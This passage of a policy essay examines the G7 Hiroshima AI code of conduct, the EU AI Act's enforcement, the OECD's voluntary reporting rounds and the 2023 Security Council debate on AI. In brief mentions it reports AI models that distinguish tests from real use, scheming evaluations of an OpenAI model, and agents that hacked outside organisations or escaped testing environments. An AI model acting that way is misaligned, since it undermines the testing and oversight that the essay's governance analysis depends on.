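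The code gives much less space to development concerns. Action 9 supports the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and asks developers to work with civil society and community groups to identify priority problems. This goes further than the American commitments, which list climate change, cancer and cyber threats. But Action 9 covers only the benefits of AI. The code does not ask developers to make their systems affordable or available in poorer countries, or to give those countries a say in how the systems work. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had complied. Sanchez-Graells thought that most developers of generative AI would struggle to show that they had followed Action 9, unless they could just point out that a general-purpose model may be useful for anything. That seems right. A company with a popular chatbot could meet Action 9 on paper by noting that some students and doctors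 use it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gives 200 volunteers with no scientific training a written planning task. Half of them may search the internet, and 10 percent of this group succeed. The other half may also use the model, and 25 percent succeed.

Running the test before release meets the first part of Action 1. The developer should also document the result and put "appropriate mitigation" in place. It might train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers or restrict some functions to approved laboratories. After that, it should test the model again, because the code calls for tests at several checkpoints, and it should involve independent testers at some stage.

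The code's standard is "unreasonable risks". The developer might argue that 75 percent of the volunteers still failed with the model's help, and that a written plan is far from a working weapon. A biosecurity expert might answer that the success rate had more than doubled, and that a single success in the real world could kill thousands of people. Both arguments are sensible, and the code contains no threshold or method for choosing between them.

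The code comes closest to a duty to halt in its preamble, under which organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which the G7 calls "not acceptable". Taken seriously, this could rule out the release. But the developer judges for itself whether the risk is substantial, and it can argue that the new filters have changed how it is deploying the model. The same sentence also covers crime, where the guiding principles are stricter than the code. The code's wording is "promote criminal misuse", while the principles use "enable criminal misuse", which can also cover a model that enables a crime its developer never promoted.

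Action 5 could supply the missing threshold. If the developer had already published a policy against releasing any model that raised novices' success above a certain level, outsiders could check the test result against that level. However, the code lets the developer decide what the policy says, including whether it sets such a limit.

Action 6 becomes more important after a result like this, because a thief could run the model without its filters. The code offers less guidance if the developer intends to publish the weights itself, because Action 6 is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" and the developer would have sanctioned this one. After publication, the developer could no longer monitor how people used the model or withdraw it, so the decision to publish would depend entirely on what it considered reasonable under Action 1.

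If the developer goes ahead, it should publish details of its evaluations and red-teaming under Action 3. Those details could be dangerous if they helped someone repeat the volunteers' success. The American commitments allowed companies to leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The G7 did not repeat this exception, but it introduced the report's contents with "for example", so a developer could probably publish the conclusion and withhold the method. Under Action 4, the developer should share information about the dangerous capability with other developers and the relevant authorities, but the code sets no deadline and names no authority. After release, the developer should watch for misuse under Action 2.

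The remaining actions contribute less. Watermarks would do little to stop someone from following instructions. Research under Action 8 might produce better safeguards for later models, and common standards under Action 10 might let laboratories compare their results. Action 11 deals with bias, privacy and copyright in training data, so removing dangerous biology from the data would fall under Action 1. Action 9 might even be a reason for release, because the knowledge that helps a novice could also help researchers develop vaccines.

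After this test, one developer could follow the code by cancelling the release, and another by releasing the model with strong filters. A third might release it unchanged, with a warning in the transparency report. That would be hard to reconcile with Action 1, which asks for mitigation, but the G7 gave nobody the authority to decide whether the developer had followed the code or to stop it.

Companies have since faced a similar choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The code permits such releases. According to the same report, models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, a problem the G7 did not anticipate. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker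 evidence of safety than it would have been in 2023.

### The case against "as appropriate"

The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" each appear seven times in the code. Critics can reasonably say that they let a developer excuse itself from almost anything, but they weaken the code more in some actions than in others. In Action 4, "as appropriate" lets a company tell the authorities about a dangerous capability in confidence, which is sensible. In Action 1, the phrase applies to the whole list of risks, so a developer that considers CBRN tests inappropriate for its model can skip them and still say it follows the code. This is a serious weakness, because a developer often has to test for a dangerous capability to know that a model lacks it.

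Sanchez-Graells also noted that the G7 asks organisations to act in a manner "commensurate to the risks" without explaining how to assess risks or sort them into levels. The EU and the UK could both support the code despite their nearly opposite approaches to regulation, which suggested to Sanchez-Graells that the text was open to very different interpretations. Industry-led technical standards might then supply the missing detail, and companies would in effect be writing their own rules.

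The main reply is that the G7 needed a text that would work under several legal systems, so the code allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to the actions. Such deference is common in international AI guidance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of guidelines from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which leave national laws in place while encouraging members to align their frameworks. This aim is usually called interoperability, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes it as a key objective of the Hiroshima Process. In their 2024 statement, the G7's leaders promised to work harder on it, while accepting that their policy instruments might vary.

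Interoperability could mean that a developer runs one set of tests and writes one report that regulators in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington all accept. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that compatible rules would spare companies duplicate costs. Two days after the code appeared, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked in the title of a client memorandum, *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), whether the code might be a common thread in a patchwork of national rules.

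But shared headings will not save a company much work if each regulator wants a different test. Interoperability therefore needs some of the detail that the critics found missing. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are sympathetic to the code, concede that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend agreed definitions, a common framework for assessing risk, and standard reporting formats.

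Part of the problem is that no court or regulator interprets the code's vague terms. Ordinary laws also use words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", and they work because courts and regulators gradually decide what those words mean in particular cases. Under the code, each developer decides what "appropriate" means. The code is therefore a very weak restraint on a company that wants to release a risky model. The defence based on interoperability does not change that, though it is a better defence of the code as a draft for laws that others will write.

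### Legal force

The code is soft law, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty from the G7. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies formally signed up to some national commitments but not to the code. Some companies expressed support in their own words. Anthropic, for instance, stated in November 2023 that the code would "inform our development and deployment practices" (quoted in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024). The statement does not specify which actions the company would take or by when.

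Soft law can still acquire legal effects indirectly. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways in which this could happen to the code:

- Two companies could refer to it in a contract, so that a breach of the code became a breach of the contract.
- A court could consult it when deciding whether a developer had been negligent.
- Companies could follow it because they expected similar regulation later.
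- A government could copy it into national rules or refer to it there.

The EU went further than Japan, which built the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI systems into its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Those guidelines are voluntary, so the principles gained an official place in Japanese policy without becoming binding.

### The EU's binding rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". An introductory passage on those risks, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified. It then repeats most of the G7's list, including self-copying models and the chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The White House text refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use".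 The G7 text omits the comma after "design", and so does the AI Act.

This is the best evidence that the code worked as a shared text. Within a year, a list that began as a promise by American companies had helped to explain a binding European law. The G7 had left out problems of control when a model does not act in line with human intent, and EU legislators added them. Bengio and colleagues note that the Bletchley Declaration had also covered control. A recital helps people interpret a law but does not impose duties by itself. The Act's articles impose those.

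Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider that learns it is developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

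If the developer in the worked example offered its model in the EU, it would still have to begin with its own judgement of how much help to a novice is too much, because a general duty to mitigate sets no limit. But the Commission could examine the model, disagree and require stronger safeguards. The Act also has firmer rules on copyright. The G7's principles call for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the code weakens this to a measure that developers "could include". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content.

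The effect of these powers will depend on how the Commission uses them. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those are not enough. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is small for the task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

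By October 2026 the EU AI Act faced its first difficult case, an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped from a testing environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. The G7's voluntary text is clearer on this point than the binding law, because Action 1 applies throughout development and calls for testing in secure environments.

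## What companies reported under the G7 code

The G7 has no power to demand information from the companies its code addresses, so reporting is voluntary. In March 2024, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), G7 ministers meeting in Trento tasked the OECD with developing the monitoring tools they had promised. Organisations answer the resulting questionnaire about themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers.

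### How the reporting framework works

Twenty organisations tested a draft of the reporting framework in the summer of 2024, and the OECD published a report on the pilot on 23 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The finished framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had promised to take part, of which six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese.

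The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, which together cover all eleven actions in the code:

| Section | Questions | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Classifying risks, red-teaming, use of outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Harmful bias, copyright, privacy, protection of model weights |
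| Transparency reporting | 5 | Documents on what a system can do, sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Staff training, sharing information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, watermarks |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | Research on security, fairness and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Digital literacy, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |

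All but one of the questions call for a written answer, and the OECD set no limit on length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours to complete. That is enough time to summarize existing policies, but not to carry out a fresh examination of how well they work.

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an evaluation from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI systems may report if it is in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not take part. Bogen and colleagues also counted 13 countries in the Hiroshima Process's own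 Friends Group, among them Indonesia, Viet Nam, Kenya and Nigeria, whose organisations could not report under the code even though their governments could support it.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, under the first version's rules its staff checked that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but not whether the answers were true. An organisation that completed the form could appear with its logo on a page called the HAIP Brand, which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD reserved the right to remove an organisation that had acted inconsistently with its report, but did not undertake to look for such cases.

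### The first round

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and a twentieth followed in May. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September, analysed those twenty reports. Five more arrived between October and December, bringing the first round to 25.

Among the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in April 2025. Amazon, which had also promised to report, did so at the end of October. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI did not take part. Bogen and colleagues, who reviewed the first 24 reports, counted nine from Japan and seven from the United States. The rest came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. No British, French or Italian organisation reported, although all three governments had negotiated the code.

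The group also included organisations far from the frontier of AI. Three had fewer than ten employees, and one was Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The G7 had written its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that infers how to produce predictions, content or decisions. The school's report contains little evidence about whether the code restrains the companies it was meant for.

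### What the OECD found

The OECD summarised the practices described in the twenty reports under the seven headings of the questionnaire. The summary covers only what companies chose to describe, not how often they followed those practices or what companies that did not submit reports were doing.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that most organisations identified risks by combining numerical measures with expert judgement. Larger technology firms concentrated on systemic risks, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. An earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, gives societal bias and large-scale misuse as examples of systemic risks, and says that smaller organisations focused more on risks in their own industry.

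Red-teaming was common, and several organisations used AI tools to test other AI systems. All the organisations in the earlier summary described several layers of security, such as secure test environments, filters and real-time monitoring. Many of these are ordinary good practice for any company that holds valuable data.

Companies had made less progress on marking content. Most told users when they were dealing with AI, through a notice or the product's design, but only a few large firms were trying out watermarks or cryptographic labels. The code allows for this with a caveat about technical feasibility. Companies also differed widely in how much they disclosed about their training data.

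In their answers on public benefit, organisations described projects in health, education, accessibility and climate, including AI that helps diagnose tuberculosis. Some were adapting tools for underserved regions. These answers are the closest the reports come to addressing development concerns. Action 9 calls for organisations to prioritise such work, but a list of projects does not show that they did.

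Twenty volunteers are too few to support the OECD's view that the reporting framework was a "quiet but significant revolution" and that transparency was becoming the norm. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, used a language model to find passages about 24 kinds of AI risk, and had people check the results. They estimated that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies, and 32 percent of the top 100, had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk.

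### Weapons and loss of control against bias and privacy

The OECD's questions in 2025 favoured rights concerns. It asked directly about harmful bias, privacy and copyright, but not about CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-copying models, although these are three of the first four risks in Action 1 of the code. The cybersecurity questions are about attacks on the company, not attacks that its model might help someone carry out. A company could still raise such dangers under the broader questions on "unreasonable" or "systemic" risks, but the OECD defined neither term.

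Companies could interpret the question about systemic risks loosely. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it by discussing child sexual abuse material first, then elections. OpenAI's research on CBRN risks comes third, in the same item as its research on which jobs AI might affect. All of these subjects are serious, but a reader comparing how developers handle the danger of mass death would have to search under several headings.

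OpenAI does cover that danger elsewhere in the report. It says it tests models for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for "model autonomy", which is close to the self-copying risk in the code. It also mentions that an outside group, Apollo, tested its o1 model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The OECD found a small number of organisations exploring security problems connected with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Neither of the OECD's two summaries gives the number of reports that mentioned biological weapons or loss of control.

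Saeri and colleagues counted the AI risks that companies acknowledged in annual reports and other company documents, rather than in answers to the OECD. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk, 35 percent weapons and cyberattacks, and 26 percent loss of privacy. Only 2 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users do not want. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and 15 percent misalignment.

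The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies and which write about misalignment more than most. It also includes many banks, retailers and manufacturers that have little reason to discuss the subject. The comparison among general-purpose developers is harder to attribute to the choice of companies, and it suggests that catastrophic risk is too broad a category for describing what companies disclose. They discuss weapons and cyberattacks nearly as readily as discrimination, but most of them leave out loss of control.

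### Two answers to the same question

The first question on the form is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The code uses unreasonable risk as a standard but does not define it, so the answers could have been very useful.

OpenAI's lengthy response describes its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI also sorts risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those it considers unacceptable. It lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias, false information and help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. One area is "system oversight and control", which OpenAI explains as poor human supervision and unclear procedures, not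 as a model that resists control.

OpenAI describes a policy with two levels, the higher of which can stop development, but does not say where either level begins. In the example from the previous section, a model raised novices' success at planning a biological weapon from 10 to 25 percent. A reader could not tell from OpenAI's answer whether that model counts as "High", or what safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI defines an unacceptable risk as one "above tolerance", which is circular unless it also says what it tolerates.

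Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers are similar, though it discusses a few subjects directly, such as training all new staff in Anthropic's policy on severe risks.

There is a decent case for Anthropic's approach, since the hub contains real information and readers willing to follow a link did not need it copied into another form. But the company can change its own pages at any time. By July 2026, the page of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* that the report had referred to described how the company complied with SB 53, a California law that did not exist in April 2025. Anyone reading the report in 2026 would therefore find a later answer, and would need an archived copy of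 the page to learn what Anthropic had meant in 2025. OpenAI's text is vague, but it is fixed and dated, so a reader can compare it with what the company later writes or does.

The two reports are fairly typical. Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and that a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and few gave figures such as error rates or test results. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny had the staff to answer in detail, but they gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had already published.

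The OECD's questions were partly at fault. Asking whether a company has a privacy policy reveals little more than whether one exists. Bogen and colleagues wanted the OECD to ask who can stop a release, how independent the safety team is from the product team, and whether an outsider has audited any of the answers.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version kept the seven sections but replaced many open questions with checklists, followed by shorter written answers. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications on them or deploy finished systems, and symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. For instance, the question about sources of training data is recommended only for model developers.

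The OECD also added catastrophic risk by name to its reporting form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. A company can tick a box to show that it requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy" as examples. It must then explain how it decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". It can optionally give examples of situations in which its own systems could pose such a risk.

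Several new questions concern agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. Organisations that develop or deploy these systems must indicate which controls they use, such as limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs. They can also choose "Not currently implemented", which makes it easy to admit that controls are missing. Other questions cover risks from several agents interacting and the isolation of test systems from the internet. Isolation became a more pressing issue within months, when the EU began to investigate AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

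The new treatment of systemic risks is limited. A question about public documents has a checkbox for a system's capabilities and limitations, including suitable uses "or indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks". Because of the "or", a company can tick the box without having published any threshold. The OECD also doesn't propose any thresholds, so two companies that tick the box may mean very different levels of danger.

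The revision was mainly meant to attract more participants. In its press release, the OECD (2026) said that it was focusing particularly on small and medium-sized enterprises and extending reporting beyond developers of large models to "the broader ecosystem". Small firms had found the first version hard. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often does not know how the model's developer chose its training data. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for such firms, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations of everyone else, but the OECD chose a single form for all participants.

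### The reports of 2026

By the launch, more than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI, had pledged to report under version 2.0. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. By the end of November, it had listed 35 published reports from 2026, 31 of them posted on 2 October. They included reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were still absent, although Mistral AI had pledged to report. Amazon had also pledged but had not filed a second report. Fewer than half of the organisations that made pledges in May had reported by the end of November, although the OECD accepts reports at any time and some may be late.

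France had no reports in the first round and ten in 2026, more than any other country. Japan, which led the first round, had eight, and Britain and Italy still had none. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and Japan had started the process, so the most likely explanation is that organisations report when their own government asks them to. The French group includes RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and several small companies. The 2026 round achieved the OECD's aim of wider participation, but it added little information about the most dangerous models, because nearly all the developers of such models that reported in 2026 had also reported the year before.

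### Whether reporting changed anything

The best evidence for the reporting framework concerns its effects inside organisations. Several told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Bogen and colleagues, who supplemented their reading with interviews and a survey with 110 responses, also found that the process helped organisations identify gaps and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, because a company that has to write down who handles incidents may discover that it has not assigned anyone.

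The evidence is still weak. It comes mostly from organisations describing an exercise they chose to do, and nobody measured their practices before and after. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework later reported, so some of those who knew it best did not think it was worth the few hours it took. Brookings also receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the evaluation's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties probably did not distort the evaluation much, given how critical it is of large developers.

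Saeri and colleagues identified a more basic problem that remains in version 2.0. The form does not require an organisation to state which AI risks it faces, or which of its safeguards deals with which risk. A company could therefore file a complete report about its risk management without naming any risks or safeguards. This flaw in the form does not show that any company has filed such a report, and OpenAI named many risks in 2025 without being required to. But the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to use the gap, and a monitoring tool should work on them too.

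The two findings are compatible because they concern different benefits. A firm can learn from filling in a form even if nobody else reads it, and this probably helps smaller organisations most, since the largest developers already had policies on severe risks. Outsiders who want to know whether a company follows the code need specific, comparable answers that somebody has checked. After two rounds, the reports show that most leading Western developers were willing to describe their practices under the G7's headings, but not that any of them complied with the code.

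Companies would resist more demanding reports. The OECD found that participants strongly objected to any ranking of their answers because they thought it would penalize honesty and discourage others from joining. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that leaves it out. But Bogen and colleagues point out that if customers cannot compare reports, a company with better practices than its rivals gains little from reporting them.

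Climate reporting suggests a way to address this problem. Companies began with voluntary and inconsistent disclosures, then adopted a common format, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. The G7's framework differs because it is voluntary, and the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions.

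## The Security Council debate of 18 July 2023

Three months before the G7 published its code of conduct, the Security Council met for just over two hours to discuss AI. Its fifteen members had no text to negotiate, so each could emphasise whatever it liked. Their statements therefore show their separate priorities better than a compromise document would, though governments wrote them partly with allies and rivals in mind.

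### Why Britain called the meeting

In July 2023, Britain held the Security Council's monthly rotating presidency. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that his government wanted a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks. Britain also had an AI safety summit to promote, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced on 7 June. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the Council meeting as part of a broader British campaign.

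That campaign was also about Britain's own position. *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, a UK government press release for the day of the meeting, advertised a national AI industry with over 50,000 workers and called the country "well-placed to convene" discussions. *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance* (Massoud, 2023) reported that London was seeking a global leadership role. The government may also have been worried about the technology, but any government that hosts a safety summit has an interest in persuading others that safety matters, whether or not it is worried itself.

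The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, had suggested that the meeting would concentrate on weapons. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* reports that on 3 July she gave unregulated autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons as two examples of what could go wrong. She named the same two areas to the British campaign group UNA-UK (the United Nations Association), which quoted her in *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023).

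Before the meeting, Britain circulated a concept note, which is attached to Woodward's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The note starts with the benefits of AI, which might help the UN to analyse conflicts, monitor ceasefires in real time, clear mines and check compliance with sanctions. The UN's refugee agency already used a system called Project Jetson to predict where people would be forced to move. AI might also speed up drug discovery, improve weather forecasts and support education.

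In the section on risks, Britain wrote that many leading experts had warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. It listed "AI frontier risks", including biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The rest of the section covers armed conflict, deepfakes and the danger that someone might hijack a poorly protected AI system. Britain cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work.

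Britain ended the note with three questions for members, about responsible AI and sustainable development, the use of AI in the UN's own peace work, and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would worsen conflicts. It did not ask about extinction or loss of control. Several delegations talked mostly about peacekeeping and development, as a delegation would if it only answered the questions.

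### The speakers

Two weeks before the meeting, Security Council Report expected the outside experts to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 17 July Britain had replaced them with Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both pairs included someone from a leading Western AI developer and an expert from China, which suggests that Britain wanted to keep China involved.

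James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting until Woodward replaced him later in the morning. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also sent ministers. The other eleven members sent diplomats, including China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, and the American and Russian deputy ambassadors.

### Guterres, Clark and Yi Zeng

António Guterres spoke first. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council, he told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that failing to act would betray present and future generations. He gave this warning two sentences, after a much longer list of nearer harms:

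- bias, discrimination and new forms of authoritarian surveillance
- terrorist, criminal or state use of AI that could cause death and trauma on a vast scale
- cyberattacks on infrastructure and on the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations
- disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes
- accidents and malfunctions
- the combination of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics

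He gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could cross borders with little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The second reason limits comparisons with nuclear arms control, because inspectors can detect uranium much more easily than a copied file.

Most of Guterres's specific requests were about weapons and security. He wanted governments to negotiate norms for military AI, agree on oversight of AI in counter-terrorism, and conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. He also asked them to accept that humans must always control nuclear weapons. He made no similar requests about existential risk, which he left to the new UN entity he supported creating and the advisory board he was setting up.

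Jack Clark argued that governments should not leave AI development to companies alone. Companies had the computers, data and money, so they would probably continue to decide how the technology developed. The two main dangers Clark saw in this were misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and unpredictability. Developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", so a system might show problems after release that nobody had found in the laboratory.

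To explain the political stakes, Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people could buy and sell at the speed of a computer. Anyone with enough money and data could create an "artificial expert", and whoever sold such labour would gain influence. Clark thought governments should be able to test AI systems as employers test people before giving them critical jobs, such as those in the emergency services. There were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without such standards, companies would know more than the governments trying to regulate them.

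This was a practical argument that could lead to policy. Three months later the G7 asked developers for the kind of testing Clark had described. But a test result cannot determine how much danger is acceptable, and Clark did not propose who should decide. His remedy also suited Anthropic, which could afford elaborate tests. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando, mentioned sceptics who feared that regulation would favour rich companies over smaller ones. Clark acknowledged a version of this problem, warning that without good public evaluation there was a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant for them.

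Clark did not mention extinction, although the head of Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction risk seven weeks earlier. When publishing the speech in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) wrote that safety and the concentration of power were linked problems. Clark argued that even a complete solution to safety might be worth little if concentrated power then made society unstable, and thought many people in AI safety gave too little attention to the concentration of power.

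Yi Zeng, giving a personal view, made the strongest claim of the morning when he said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, AI might exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what humans, life and death were, and people had not found a way to protect themselves. In the long term, he argued, people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

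Zeng also said that current AI systems have no real understanding and are "not truly intelligent". Such systems could still be dangerous because they do not understand the damage they are doing. A weakness of the near-term argument is that Zeng did not explain how a system that manipulates people would kill all of them, rather than cause serious but limited harm. The long-term argument is more familiar and assumes only that people will one day build systems much more capable than themselves.

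The version in the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) differs slightly from the record, as Zeng wrote there of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also published the text the day after the meeting.

Zeng's main proposal was that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because experts would reach agreement more easily than diplomats. Zeng also wanted humans to keep control of all AI-enabled weapons, make every final decision on nuclear weapons and conduct their own diplomatic negotiations. Many members supported human control of weapons, but none took up the working group in its statement.

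### Members worried about losing control

Mozambique, China and Ecuador each treated loss of control or the destruction of humanity as a danger that governments should address.

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, warned that AI was advancing so quickly that people might no longer be able to control it safely. He said some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He proposed an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor AI, but only if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits this condition and instead says Mozambique noted that credible evidence of a "real risk" existed and therefore wanted an agreement.

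The difference matters because the condition might allow governments that disagreed about the danger to agree in advance on what would change their minds. However, Gonçalves did not say what would count as credible evidence or who would judge it, and negotiations that began only after the evidence appeared might finish too late. Some of his own evidence was also poor. He described AI models as "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was an exaggeration in 2023.

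Speaking for China, Zhang Jun presented five principles: ethics first, safety and control, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Under the second, he called for humans to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and for governments to ensure that risks beyond human control did not occur. China also wanted systems to be tested throughout their life and leading technology companies to have clear responsibility. These ideas are close to Clark's and to the later G7 code.

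But Zhang did not say who would order a pause. He wanted each country to set up a system of governance suited to its own conditions, which would leave each government to decide on its own pause. A pause in one country might achieve little if developers elsewhere continued. He also complained about exclusive clubs and accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technological progress, probably referring to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Zhang thus gave a reason for China to cooperate with the United States on control, while raising a grievance that would make such cooperation harder.

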